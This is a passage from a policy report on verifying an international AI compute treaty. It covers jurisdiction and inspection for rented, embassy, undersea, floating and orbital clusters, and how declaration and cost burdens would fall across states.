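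Requiring China to report its developers' large foreign rentals would help, provided operators also had to identify their customers so that inspectors could check the reports. The treaty could then count the hardware towards Malaysia's total and hold China responsible for the training run. The United States would also have some influence over the site because the chips are American, but it could use that influence for its own commercial or strategic ends. China might therefore prefer a treaty rule on rentals to one that the United States could change alone.

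### Hosts outside the treaty

A state that has not joined the treaty has no duty to declare anything or admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues warn that a US–China halt without global enforcement would last only until the next-closest developer elsewhere caught up, probably within a couple of years. They expect a coalition led by the two countries to attract nearly all other states by offering security benefits and access to AI infrastructure and by threatening economic sanctions. If some host countries still refuse to join, treaty members could regulate their own companies, restrict chip exports or forbid renting.

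Regulating companies is the only one of these measures that could directly affect chips already installed in the host state. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a mild version of this. A party with a facility in a non-member state must take "all necessary measures" to get inspectors in. If it fails, it has to show that it tried, and the facility remains unchecked. Under an AI treaty, the operator of such a facility could at least send serial numbers and job records to the treaty body, but inspectors could not confirm them on site.

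The Convention is stricter about the most dangerous chemicals, those in Schedule 1, which no party may produce or use outside the territory of the parties. An equivalent AI rule would bar members' companies from operating covered clusters in non-member states. This would work well for new sites, but at an existing site the host could seize the building and its chips when the company left. The rule would also miss sites with local operators. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects in places such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa that had no identifiable American or Chinese operator.

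Conditions on chip exports would affect more hosts, because they apply no matter who operates the site. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project in the study whose chips they could identify. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that failed to comply with international safeguards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a system in which national agencies would license sales according to the buyer, the intended use and the quantity. Buyers would report how they used the chips, and inspectors could visit the largest buyers.

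The IAEA's older safeguards are a precedent for inspecting supplied equipment in a state that has not joined a general treaty. Under the rules reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the IAEA could apply safeguards when a supply agreement called for them or all its parties requested them. The IAEA describes these safeguards as centred on facilities, but they also covered nuclear material produced with the supplied facility. An exporter could similarly make every large sale of chips conditional on access to the building that housed them. Extending the condition to models trained on the chips would be much harder, because inspectors cannot track copies of a model.

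Export conditions have less effect once a state has enough chips. At half of peak speed with 8-bit numbers, a host with 100,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days without receiving another chip. Ansari notes that export controls also depend on governments being able to verify how chips are used after sale and detect shipments diverted through third countries, but the controls do not provide these abilities. Scher and Thiergart doubt that shared controls could survive if a member decided to break them. Policy can also change quickly without a treaty breach. An article on the legal news site Mondaq contrasts the broad licensing rules for chip exports under President Biden with the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips in China in return for 15% of the revenue.

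A ban on renting would prohibit treaty members' developers from using undeclared clusters in non-member states. It would hurt a host country that built data centers mainly for foreign customers, as some countries in the Gulf and Southeast Asia might. But a developer could evade the ban by renting through a shell company, and the ban would not affect the host's own AI programme.

Export conditions look like the best general rule because they cover the most future sites. Members would still need to regulate their own companies to influence existing sites, and could pressure hosts commercially with a rental ban. A state with its own developers and operators and a large stock of chips could withstand all three measures, at least for a few years.

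### Data embassies

A country that has joined the treaty may still have given up the right to enter some data centers on its soil. In a data embassy, the host country agrees that another state's law will govern data or servers there. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) traces the idea to Estonia, which suffered large cyberattacks in 2007 and signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep copies of essential government records there. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

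These sites protect government records and are probably far too small to train an advanced model. Newer arrangements also allow computing. Bahrain has a law that lets foreign law apply to approved cloud services, and Saudi Arabia has drafted a Global AI Hub Law with three kinds of hub:

- A private hub would be a dedicated site operating only under the guest state's law.
- In an extended hub, an operator or its customers could run work under the guest state's law.
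- In a virtual hub, foreign work would run under foreign legal authority in a shared data center.

The agreement between host and guest would determine whether treaty inspectors could enter. The World Economic Forum says Estonia's site has strong inviolability, similar to that of diplomatic premises. A host could not promise inspectors access to such a site without the guest's consent. A territorial rule would therefore require the host to declare a cluster whose contents it might have no right to count.

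If both states belonged to the treaty, the guest could take on the duties of the inspected state, as it would under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the host would help inspectors reach the site. If the guest had not joined, the Convention's rule would require the host only to take all necessary measures to secure access and, if it failed, to show that it had tried. This rule is weak for data embassies because the host may itself have blocked access by granting immunity. An AI treaty should forbid members to grant immunity to a covered cluster unless their agreement with the guest allows inspections.

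Guests could accept such a clause more easily if it covered the hardware but not the data, so that inspectors never opened a foreign government's files. This should be fairly simple in a virtual hub, where the foreign law covers the work but the building stays under Saudi law. Checks on what the chips compute would be much harder to agree on. The World Economic Forum recommends letting guests encrypt their data without sharing the keys, and a host that accepted this could not show inspectors what a guest was running.

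## Facilities at sea, under water and in orbit

A state can declare the data centers on its land and let inspectors in. Companies have also run servers on the seabed and sent AI chips into orbit, and at least one plans data centers on barges. The duty to declare such sites would have to be based on the law of the sea or space law, and inspectors could not simply walk in and examine the hardware.

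### Servers on the seabed

An underwater data center is a sealed steel capsule full of servers. A cable from shore carries power and data, and seawater removes the heat. The site therefore has no chillers or cooling towers to spot in satellite images.

Microsoft tested underwater data centers in Project Natick, first with a single rack off California in 2015, then with a larger capsule off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1% of the servers in the Orkney capsule failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft credited the dry nitrogen inside and the absence of staff who might knock a cable loose. It still closed the project and decided not to sell them, according to Canakci (2026), in *World's 1st wind-powered underwater data center in China*.

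The only company now running commercial ones is HiCloud, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Highlander.

| Project | Size | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Natick, Orkney, 2018–2020 | 864 servers in one capsule | 240 kW |
| Highlander, Hainan, since 2023 | About 800 servers in two capsules | Unclear |
| Highlander, Shanghai, since May 2026 | About 2,000 servers in 192 racks | 2.3 MW in May 2026, 24 MW when complete |

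The server count for Shanghai comes from *China's New Underwater Data Center Has An Unexpected Power Source* (Knapp, 2026). The other figures in the table come from *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, which warns that many of them rest on company statements and press reports.

Highlander has not disclosed which chips it uses. Its full plan for Hainan, with 100 capsules, would provide 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, equivalent to only 1,000 to 2,000 H100s, depending on the number format. The Shanghai site could cross a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents once complete, but only if AI chips used a large part of its 24 MW. It is not fully submerged, so it should be easier to find than a capsule on the seabed.

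### A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents

In the same study, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser examine whether a state could hide a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents under water. The cluster would draw 150 to 200 MW. It would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares, assuming 2 MW per capsule, which is more than any independently verified capsule has used. Cooling would be manageable, and so would power, since submarine cables already carry around a gigawatt.

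Networking would be harder. Copper cables between racks reach about 3 m, and the optical cables that connect racks to the nearest switches about 50 m, so engineers would have to pack everything closely and precisely.

Repairs would be the biggest problem. If hardware failed as often as it did when Meta trained Llama 3.1, 100,000 chips would have about 37 failures a day, and each capsule would have one every two or three days. On land, technicians fix many faults by hand, for instance by reseating a connector or cleaning dust off an optical fibre. Under water, a failed part stays broken until a ship raises the capsule. The American company Subsea Cloud claims it can retrieve a capsule in 4 to 16 hours, but nobody has independently demonstrated this at scale. A government could instead install a lot of spare hardware. Teague and colleagues think a rich government could make this work if it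 accepted high costs and long delays.

Repairs are a much smaller problem for a small cluster. A capsule with 1,000 H100s could break MIRI's training ban in about 29 days. At Meta's failure rate, it would have about 11 hardware failures in that time, which would disable at most 11 of its 125 servers. A treaty as strict as MIRI's would therefore have to cover single capsules, although a state could hide a cluster of that size more cheaply in an ordinary building.

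### What monitors could detect under water

A large underwater cluster would constantly warm the sea around it, but even a modest current would dilute the heat. The rise in temperature is roughly:

ΔT = P / (c × v × w × d)

Here P is the cluster's power, c is the heat that warms a cubic metre of seawater by one degree, v is the speed of the current, w is the width of the cluster, and d is the depth of water that mixes. For a 200 MW cluster 100 m wide, with 10 m of mixing and a current of 0.17 metres per second, this gives:

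200,000,000 / (4,000,000 × 0.17 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.3 °C

Sea surface temperature naturally varies by at least that much, and coastal currents are usually faster, so satellites would probably not detect the heat. A lake would be a poor hiding place because, with almost no current, a 150 MW cluster could warm the surface by 0.7 °C, or by 2.4 °C in summer.

Sound would be slightly more useful. The cluster's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating microphone could pick this up from 5 to 20 km away. The microphone would usually have to be inside the other state's territorial sea, which extends 22 km from the coast. Ships, pumping stations and wind farms make the same hum. Teague and colleagues estimate that the whole cluster would produce 127 to 147 decibels, though this could be wrong by 15 decibels either way. An offshore wind turbine produces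 about 156, so a cluster inside a wind farm could be very hard to pick out. An underwater drone with sonar could image the capsules clearly, but an alert host would probably notice it, so the treaty would need to authorise such surveys.

Satellites cannot detect capsules 30 m down, but they can monitor the shipyards and ships that a builder would need. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure hulls. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables of this size. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help spot ships that have switched off their transponders. Ships would also return to the site repeatedly to make repairs. Monitors could still miss a cable that a state laid before the treaty took effect or disguised as part of a commercial project.

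Teague and colleagues conclude that hidden sites on land are the more likely concern. A state could put a cluster in a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can reach the hardware and deliveries attract little attention. Their estimates of heat and sound are rough calculations, not measurements of a working cluster, but their conclusion depends more on the evidence about repairs and construction, which is better.

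### Floating data centers and the law of the sea

NetworkOcean, an American start-up, has a long-term plan for barges that would draw 200 MW or more and says it has reserved 2,048 H100s. When Teague and colleagues reviewed the project, the company had not yet deployed even a 0.5 MW test capsule in San Francisco Bay, and two Californian agencies had pointed out that it lacked permits.

A data center on a barge is easy to photograph, but with seawater cooling it would lack some of the equipment that identifies a data center on land. It can also move, so inspectors would have to track it between visits. The transponder and radar methods that work for cable ships would also work for barges.

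The state required to declare a floating or underwater site would depend on the site's distance from the coast and on whether it counts as an installation or a ship. The main rules are in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The United States has not joined the Convention but accepts most of these rules as customary law.

| Area | Jurisdiction over an installation | Jurisdiction over a ship |
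|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles | Coastal state | Mainly the coastal state, with a right of passage for foreign ships |
| Exclusive economic zone, up to 200 nautical miles | Coastal state (Articles 56 and 60) | Mainly the flag state |
| Continental shelf, sometimes beyond 200 nautical miles | Coastal state (Articles 60 and 80) | Flag state, beyond 200 nautical miles |
| High seas beyond the shelf | No coastal state | Flag state (Article 92) |

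The Shanghai site is about 10 km offshore, so China would have to declare it under any territorial rule. Further out, Article 60 gives the coastal state the exclusive right to authorise and regulate installations with an economic purpose. A commercial data center clearly has one, but a foreign military cluster might not, so the two states could dispute jurisdiction over it.

Article 60 also contains a small declaration duty. Builders must give due notice of an installation and maintain permanent warnings of its presence, mainly so that ships can avoid it. A secret data center on the seabed of the economic zone would arguably break this rule even without an AI treaty.

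The Convention does not define "ship" or "installation". A barge moored to the seabed for years looks like an installation, while one that sails between ports looks like a ship. An operator could exploit this by registering a floating data center in a country outside the AI treaty and keeping it on the high seas. No treaty member would then have a territorial duty to declare it.

Other states could not easily board it either. Article 110 generally lets a warship board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas only on a few grounds, such as suspected piracy, slave trading, unauthorised broadcasting or lack of nationality. These grounds do not include training an AI model. However, flag states can agree to boardings in advance. In 2004 the United States signed agreements with Liberia and Panama that set up a fast procedure for boarding ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction.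 An AI treaty could include similar consent, though naval ships would remain immune unless their own governments agreed.

### Orbital data centers, planned and flown

Orbital data centers have attracted much larger plans than underwater ones, but companies had flown very little hardware by early December 2026.

| Company | Planned | Flown |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to one million Starmind satellites | None |
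| Google | Clusters of 81 satellites, after a test of two in 2027 | One prototype with four AI chips |
| Starcloud | Running AI models in orbit for customers | A pathfinder satellite |

SpaceX's plan is the largest. The US communications regulator opened the application for comment in February 2026 (FCC, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers*, 2026) and approved it on 25 November, over objections from Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society (L.A. Times, *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*, 2026). The objections concerned collisions and falling debris, and Amazon has called the project a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan". The first of the satellites, called Starmind, is due in 2027 (Wall, *The heart of Starmind*, 2026), and SpaceX will lose the licence if none is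 working by 25 November 2033 (New Atlas, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*).

Google's prototype satellite was in orbit by 1 October, according to *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (Beals, 2026). Its solar panels supply about one kilowatt, and Google is using it to test how its chips cope with launch, radiation and extreme temperatures (*AI Data Centres In Space?*, Free Press Journal). Google calls the project research and does not claim to have a data center in space.

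Starcloud raised $250 million in August at a $2.3 billion valuation (Jewett, 2026, *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*). Its main difficulty is booking launches after SpaceX retires the Falcon 9 rocket in 2028, according to *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* (Dina, 2026).

SpaceX's *Starmind* page lists an average of 120 kilowatts of computing power per satellite, with a peak of 150. At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, each satellite could run about 120 H100-equivalents on average power. One satellite would exceed MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and 84 together would exceed a threshold of 10,000. SpaceX would need about 10,400 satellites to match the IT power of Colossus 2. A million satellites would hold about 120 million H100-equivalents, more than three times the rough estimate of 35 million for the whole world in late 2026.

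A licence for a million satellites is weak evidence that a million will fly, because that many would require an extraordinary number of launches. SpaceX flew a record 165 orbital missions in 2025, and Wall reports that Elon Musk is aiming for 30 launches a day by 2030.

Cost is another obstacle. SpaceX claims 70 kilowatts of computing per ton of satellite, so one megawatt would weigh about 14 tons. Free Press Journal gives current launch prices of $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram, which means launch alone would cost $21 million to $41 million. Colossus 2 cost about $38 million per megawatt, including its chips. Google thinks orbital clusters could become feasible around 2035 if launch prices fall to about $200 per kilogram, or about $3 million per megawatt.

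### Cooling a cluster in space

A satellite has no air or water to carry its heat away, so it has to radiate the heat into space from large panels. The power that a square metre of two-sided panel radiates is 2εσT⁴, where ε measures how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. For a good radiator (ε = 0.9) at 300 K, or 27 °C:

2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ ≈ 827 watts per square metre

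One megawatt needs about 1,200 square metres of panel, a square roughly 35 m on each side. This ignores heat from sunlight and the Earth, which would increase the area.

Hotter panels can be much smaller. New Atlas reports that the Starmind satellite has 110 square metres of two-sided radiator. If that is the area of one face, the panels would have to run at about 48 °C to remove 120 kilowatts and at 67 °C to remove 150. These temperatures seem reasonable for liquid-cooled chips, so the published figures are consistent with the physics.

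Outsiders could also estimate a satellite's capacity from its radiators. A 100 MW orbital cluster would need about 120,000 square metres of panel at 300 K, far too much to hide, and each Starmind satellite would be about 70 m across. An observer who knew a panel's size and temperature could calculate how much heat it was releasing. The estimate would be rough, because a 5% error in temperature changes the result by about 20%. The observer also couldn't tell from the heat whether the satellite was computing or using its power for something else, such as radar.

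### Which state answers for a satellite

No country owns any part of orbit, so a rule requiring states to declare only the clusters on their territory would leave every orbital cluster undeclared. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 fills much of this gap. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space. Article VI makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which need "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate state. A government therefore could not plausibly deny responsibility for a company's orbital cluster, which makes the position clearer than it is for rented sites on land.

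The Registration Convention, in force since 1976, already requires states to declare what they launch. The registering state must give the UN Secretary-General the satellite's registration number, its date and place of launch, its basic orbit and its "general function". It must also report, as far as feasible, when the satellite is no longer in orbit. The United States and China have both joined.

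An AI treaty could build on this register, but the current reporting duty is too weak for verification. States report "as soon as practicable", which normally means after launch, and need not mention chips or computing capacity. They can describe an object's "general function" very vaguely, and no inspector checks the description. The American licensing process was more useful to outsiders because the Starmind application became public well before the first planned launch.

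Several states may be involved in one satellite. If a Saudi company bought an AI satellite and SpaceX launched it from Texas, both Saudi Arabia and the United States would count as launching states, and they would have to agree on which of them would register it. The AI treaty could require that state to declare the chips. The customer using the chips might be in a third country, and the satellite register would not show who it was.

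### What inspection could mean

Inspectors would do most of their counting before launch. SpaceX plans to build its AI satellites at a factory in Bastrop, Texas, and hopes to produce thousands, starting in late 2027 at the earliest. Inspectors at the gate could check that each satellite held the declared chips, seal it, and follow it to the launch pad. They could check their count against the chip maker's records. A Wall report of 1 December describes an Nvidia rack with 72 AI chips that SpaceX will put in its satellites.

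A count of chips before launch should stay accurate for longer than a count at a data center on land, because technicians cannot easily add or remove chips in orbit. New Atlas reports that Starmind's modular design will allow quick hardware upgrades. If those upgrades only involve launching newer satellites, inspectors can count the new chips at the factory. Servicing satellites in orbit would make the counts less reliable.

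The same approach suits underwater capsules. Inspectors could count the chips and seal the capsule on shore, then use ship tracking to learn when somebody raised it. Inspectors should be present for every repair, since the operator could otherwise swap hardware.

After launch, telescopes and radar could confirm that a satellite was still in its declared orbit. Another satellite could approach to photograph it, but this could look like preparation for an attack. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty provides for visits to stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, on the basis of reciprocity, but the treaty has no equivalent provision for satellites in orbit. Inspectors would do better to visit the control centre on the ground, where the operator sends jobs to the satellites and may keep records of them. The operator could falsify these records, as it could at a data center on land.

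The planned satellites are also meant mainly for inference. Nvidia describes its space rack as new capacity for running AI models, and Starcloud has the same purpose. Google's design is more relevant to training, because it would fly 81 satellites within a one-kilometre radius and connect them by laser. Starmind satellites will also have fast laser links, which could make the whole constellation a single cluster under MIRI's definition. As with campuses on land, a better test is whether the operator can run one job across the satellites.

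### A clause for all three settings

A treaty could cover these sites with a clause like this:

1. This agreement applies to covered clusters at sea, under water and in outer space. Separate capsules, ships or satellites count as one cluster if their operator can run one job across them.
2. The coastal state shall declare any covered cluster on the seabed or on an installation in its territorial sea, in its exclusive economic zone or on its continental shelf. A foreign merchant ship counts as an installation once it has operated a covered cluster there for 30 days.
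3. The flag state shall declare covered clusters on all other ships, including its own warships.
4. The state of registry shall declare covered clusters in outer space.
5. If the state named above is not a party, or no such state exists, any party whose companies own or operate the cluster shall declare it.
6. The declaring state shall give at least 180 days' notice before anyone submerges or launches the chips, and shall let inspectors count them and seal their enclosure.
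7. The declaring state shall give inspectors access to the control centre and to any capsule that comes to the surface. It shall allow them to board merchant ships within 24 hours.
8. The declaring state shall report the raising of a capsule, a change of flag or the end of a satellite's time in orbit within 14 days.

The 30-day rule would keep an owner from avoiding the coastal state's duties by calling a barge a ship. An owner who moved it every 29 days would gain little, because the flag state would still have to declare it. One notice could cover a whole production batch of satellites, since separate notices for thousands of identical craft would be a pointless burden.

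The clause relies on the declaring state to obtain access, which some states would struggle to do. A small flag state may have little influence over a foreign-owned ship on the other side of the world. If the owner, operator and flag state were all outside the treaty, no party would have to declare the ship, and members could only restrict chip exports and rentals. Among members, warships would be the hardest case, because the clause requires a government to declare its own naval clusters but gives inspectors no right to board. Negotiators could ask for automated monitoring instead, though a navy would probably resist even that.

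## Where large clusters are and who would bear the burden

Almost all large clusters are on land, and most are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 is there. About 10% is in China, including chips made there, and the other 18% is spread across all other countries. The gap is widening, as the American share of new capacity was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026).

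Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) reached a similar answer from a worldwide inventory of individual data centers in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*. They identified 13.8 gigawatts (GW) of AI capacity in 2024, 67% of it in the United States, including 1.9 GW in Texas and 1.8 GW in Virginia. The rest of North America had about 0.1 GW. Ordinary data centers are more evenly spread. The United States has 43% of the world's total data center capacity, according to Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report*, so a treaty limited to AI chips would burden fewer countries than one that covered all data centers.

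Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, with Google owning the most. This share overlaps only partly with the 72% of compute located in the United States, because these companies also have sites abroad. Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent the vast majority of the compute they use, according to Epoch AI, so a duty on owners would fall first on their cloud providers.

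### What the datasets miss

China is the largest gap in these figures. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China publishes little. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute.

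ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese developers rent roughly a fifth of their compute abroad, the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. If the treaty required each state to declare the facilities on its territory, Malaysia would have to declare all three.

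China's share also depends on the unit. It has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the computing capacity, because many of its chips are slower. A threshold based on the number of chips would therefore weigh more heavily on China than one based on computing capacity. So would a threshold based on power, because Huawei's Ascend 910B chip does about a third less computing per watt than an H100, according to figures in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Huawei's Horinger site, for instance, has 170 MW of IT power but only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

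In many other countries, nobody knows which data centers run AI. Xie and colleagues found site-level evidence of AI use at only 181 of the 9,946 facilities in their inventory. They identified others from characteristics such as power and cooling, and left the rest unresolved rather than counting them as free of AI. Counting data centers does not fill this gap, because the number of buildings doesn't show how much capacity they have. A Stanford count reported in La Nación's *Estos son los países que más albergan centros de datos* gives Germany 529 data centers and China 449, yet China has about 50% more data center capacity, according to Computer Weekly.

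### Which states would have sites to declare

No census lists AI sites by country and size, so the ranges in this table are rough judgements.

| Threshold | H100-equivalents | States with an AI site to declare | Likely examples | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 100,000 | At least 3, perhaps 5–15 | United States, China, Malaysia | Moderate, and the number is rising |
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Perhaps 20–50 | Also Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, Canada | High |
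| 0.1 MW | 100 | Perhaps 60–150 | Most states with a national supercomputer or an AI company | Very high |

In the first row, the United States has many such sites and China has Horinger. Malaysia almost certainly has at least one. ChinaTalk puts the capacity added this year in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, most of it at a few sites. The upper figure of 15 allows for sites that are missing from Epoch AI's database or about to open. Saudi Arabia has 200 MW sites under construction, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* mentions plans for sites of several hundred megawatts in Australia and Japan.

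The second row starts from an Oxford University study, described by TIME, that found AI chips concentrated in only 30 countries. Elsewhere there were "compute deserts" with no AI chips for rent. Some of those 30 countries may have no site as large as 10 MW, but companies have built a great deal since the study.

The best proxy for how many countries have the smallest sites, those of 0.1 MW, is a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) counts 56 countries that have appeared on this list over three decades. The true number is probably higher, because the 100 H100s that make up roughly one such site cost only about $3 million at 2025 prices. Private companies are also investing in countries with little computing of their own. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) records announced investments by Siam.AI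 in Thailand and Converge ICT in the Philippines.

At least 70 countries use less than 0.1% of their electricity for data centers, according to Computer Weekly. In a country that generates 10 terawatt-hours a year, 0.1% is a steady supply of about 1.1 MW, enough to run eleven clusters of 0.1 MW but not one of 10 MW. Lowering the threshold from 10 MW to 0.1 MW could therefore bring in dozens of states that have no large data center.

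### Why uneven duties may be reasonable

If the danger comes from large clusters, the states that host them should have most of the duties. Scher and colleagues build MIRI's draft around the United States and China largely for this reason. The two countries have about 82% of the world's AI compute, so an agreement between them would cover most of it even before other states joined. It would also be cheaper to run. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement costs to rise as a threshold falls, because more actors become able to break the agreement.

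A state without clusters would have little to do under such a treaty. It could report that it had nothing to declare, and in return it would learn whether other states were complying. This should appeal to countries like Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, which signed the 21-country call for tighter control of AI. Most of the models they want tested come from American and Chinese companies.

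Whether smaller states would gain much assurance depends on who sees the results. In MIRI's draft, the technical body passes all the intelligence it receives to the United States and China but not to every member. A smaller state would have to trust two governments that might both prefer to overlook a violation. The other members would gain more assurance if the treaty body published its conclusions about each state, as the IAEA does in summary form.

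### Objections from leading states, small users and late entrants

The leading states could object that they would face inspections that their competitors would not. The United States would open about seven times as much capacity to inspection as China would. The Trump administration rejects all international regulation of AI and would be hard to persuade to accept an arrangement in which most inspectors worked at American sites.

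A treaty could send more inspectors to the United States but require China to disclose more new information. Analysts already know the location, owner and approximate power of the largest American sites, so declaring them would reveal fairly little. Much less is public about China's. Negotiators could trade one burden against the other, though the two governments may not see them as equal.

A low threshold would be hard on small users because many inspection costs are no lower for a small site. Inspectors' pay for fifty inspector-days a year would be up to about $30,000. That is about 1% of the price of 100 H100s, but less than a millionth of the cost of Colossus 2. Under MIRI's draft, a university with 100 H100s would also have to move them into a larger declared facility and use them remotely. If its country had no such facility, someone would have to build one, or the chips might have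 to go abroad.

Some states already bear a similar burden without a treaty. The US rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute, according to ChinaTalk. It also requires licences for advanced chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. US-headquartered buyers are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter reports the shipments monthly, and the rule does not currently cover data centers in the United States. The US government expects only about a hundred extra applications a year, so the paperwork may be bearable. But it alone sets the terms, and the affected states get no right to inspect American sites in return. A treaty that applied the same thresholds to every state could be fairer to them than the current rule.

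Late entrants have a different complaint, which applies only if the treaty limits each state's total capacity, since a duty to declare clusters does not stop anyone from building them. If negotiators based the limit on current holdings, the United States would permanently keep about 72% of the world's compute. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe will have 21 GW of AI capacity by 2031, more than all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have today combined, and a freeze would prevent most of that growth.

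A single maximum cluster size for everyone would appear fairer. Under *A Narrow Path*, the United States would have to break up or shut down its largest clusters, while a newcomer would only lose the option of building one. American and Chinese developers would still keep the models, data and experience they had gained from large clusters. A late entrant could reasonably ask for access to the results, or at least a date for reviewing the limit.

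Governments outside the two leading powers have mostly raised this complaint about AI in general. In July 2025 the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China, called for AI governance centred on the United Nations, with help for developing countries to build their own capacity. That position is compatible with declaring large sites but would be hard to reconcile with a cap based on today's shares.

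### Two nuclear arrangements

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state counts as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which limits the group to the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members must give up nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. In exchange, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all members to negotiate on disarmament.

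About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so an unequal treaty can attract nearly every state if it makes them safer. But India never joined. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister later that year, attacked the system as "nuclear apartheid" in *Foreign Affairs*. The five weapon states promised to work toward disarmament but still have their weapons, which gives other governments a good reason to distrust a similar promise about AI. Duties based on the size of a site would at least cover the states with the most compute, which a cutoff date would exempt.

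The IAEA's small quantities protocol is a more promising model because it adjusts a state's obligations to the nuclear material it has. About a hundred states have had one. To qualify, a state may have no more than about a kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium, with smaller limits on combinations, and no nuclear material in a facility. The original version, from the 1970s, suspended most of the reporting and inspection rules, which also left the IAEA unable to check whether a state still qualified.

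The IAEA's Board corrected this in 2005. Under the revised protocol, a state must report the nuclear material it has, let inspectors visit, and tell the IAEA as soon as it decides to build a facility. A state that has a facility or plans one no longer qualifies for the protocol. Saudi Arabia, which had the original version, asked in 2024 to end its protocol as it prepared to open its first research reactor.

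An AI treaty could copy the revised version. A state with no covered cluster would file a one-page return each year, allow an occasional visit, and give notice once someone decided to build a large site. The notice would matter more than it does for nuclear reactors, because a country can acquire a large cluster much faster. Converting a factory into Colossus 1 took only about four months.

### Tiers, shared costs and access to compute

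Tiered rules could reduce the burden on small states and universities without exempting them completely. For example, a state might report only its national total for clusters below 10,000 H100-equivalents, list each site between 10,000 and 100,000 and accept random visits there, and host resident inspectors at anything larger. Under a useful exemption in the Chemical Weapons Convention, laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes need not declare that production, even though these are the most dangerous chemicals on the convention's lists.

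Tiers would satisfy someone who thinks danger starts with large clusters, but not Scher and colleagues, who want monitoring above 16 H100s. On their view, a national total for small clusters would be useless unless inspectors could trace the individual chips.

Sharing the cost of inspections is technically easier. Keeping two inspectors on duty day and night at a hundred large sites would cost up to $130 million a year in pay. Members could divide this by the UN's scale of contributions, which depends mainly on national income, or by each state's share of AI compute:

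| Payer | By the UN scale for 2025–2027 | By share of AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $29 million | $94 million |
| China | $26 million | $13 million |
| All other states | $75 million | $23 million |

The UN scale would make states with hardly any clusters pay more than half of the total. Charging by compute would greatly reduce their share and also save China money. The poorest states pay 0.001% under the UN scale, or $1,300 of this total, so the difference matters mostly to countries such as Japan and Germany. The chemical treaty is a precedent for charging the states that create the work, since its members must normally pay for inspections of their own chemical weapons stocks and of their destruction. Since five companies own most of the world's AI chips, governments could recover the money through a fee on each declared site.

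Access to compute would be the largest concession and the hardest to deliver. It resembles the promise of peaceful technology in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Belfield and Scher and colleagues both include a version of it. The world has roughly 35 million H100-equivalents of compute. One percent of that would be 350,000, or 3,500 for each of a hundred states, which is far more than most of them have now.

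The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) judges that efforts to widen access to compute are unlikely to meaningfully reduce the divide in AI research, partly because skilled researchers are concentrated in the United States and China. It also notes a lack of evidence on what would work. Compute might help a country run existing models in its hospitals or schools without enabling it to develop leading ones.

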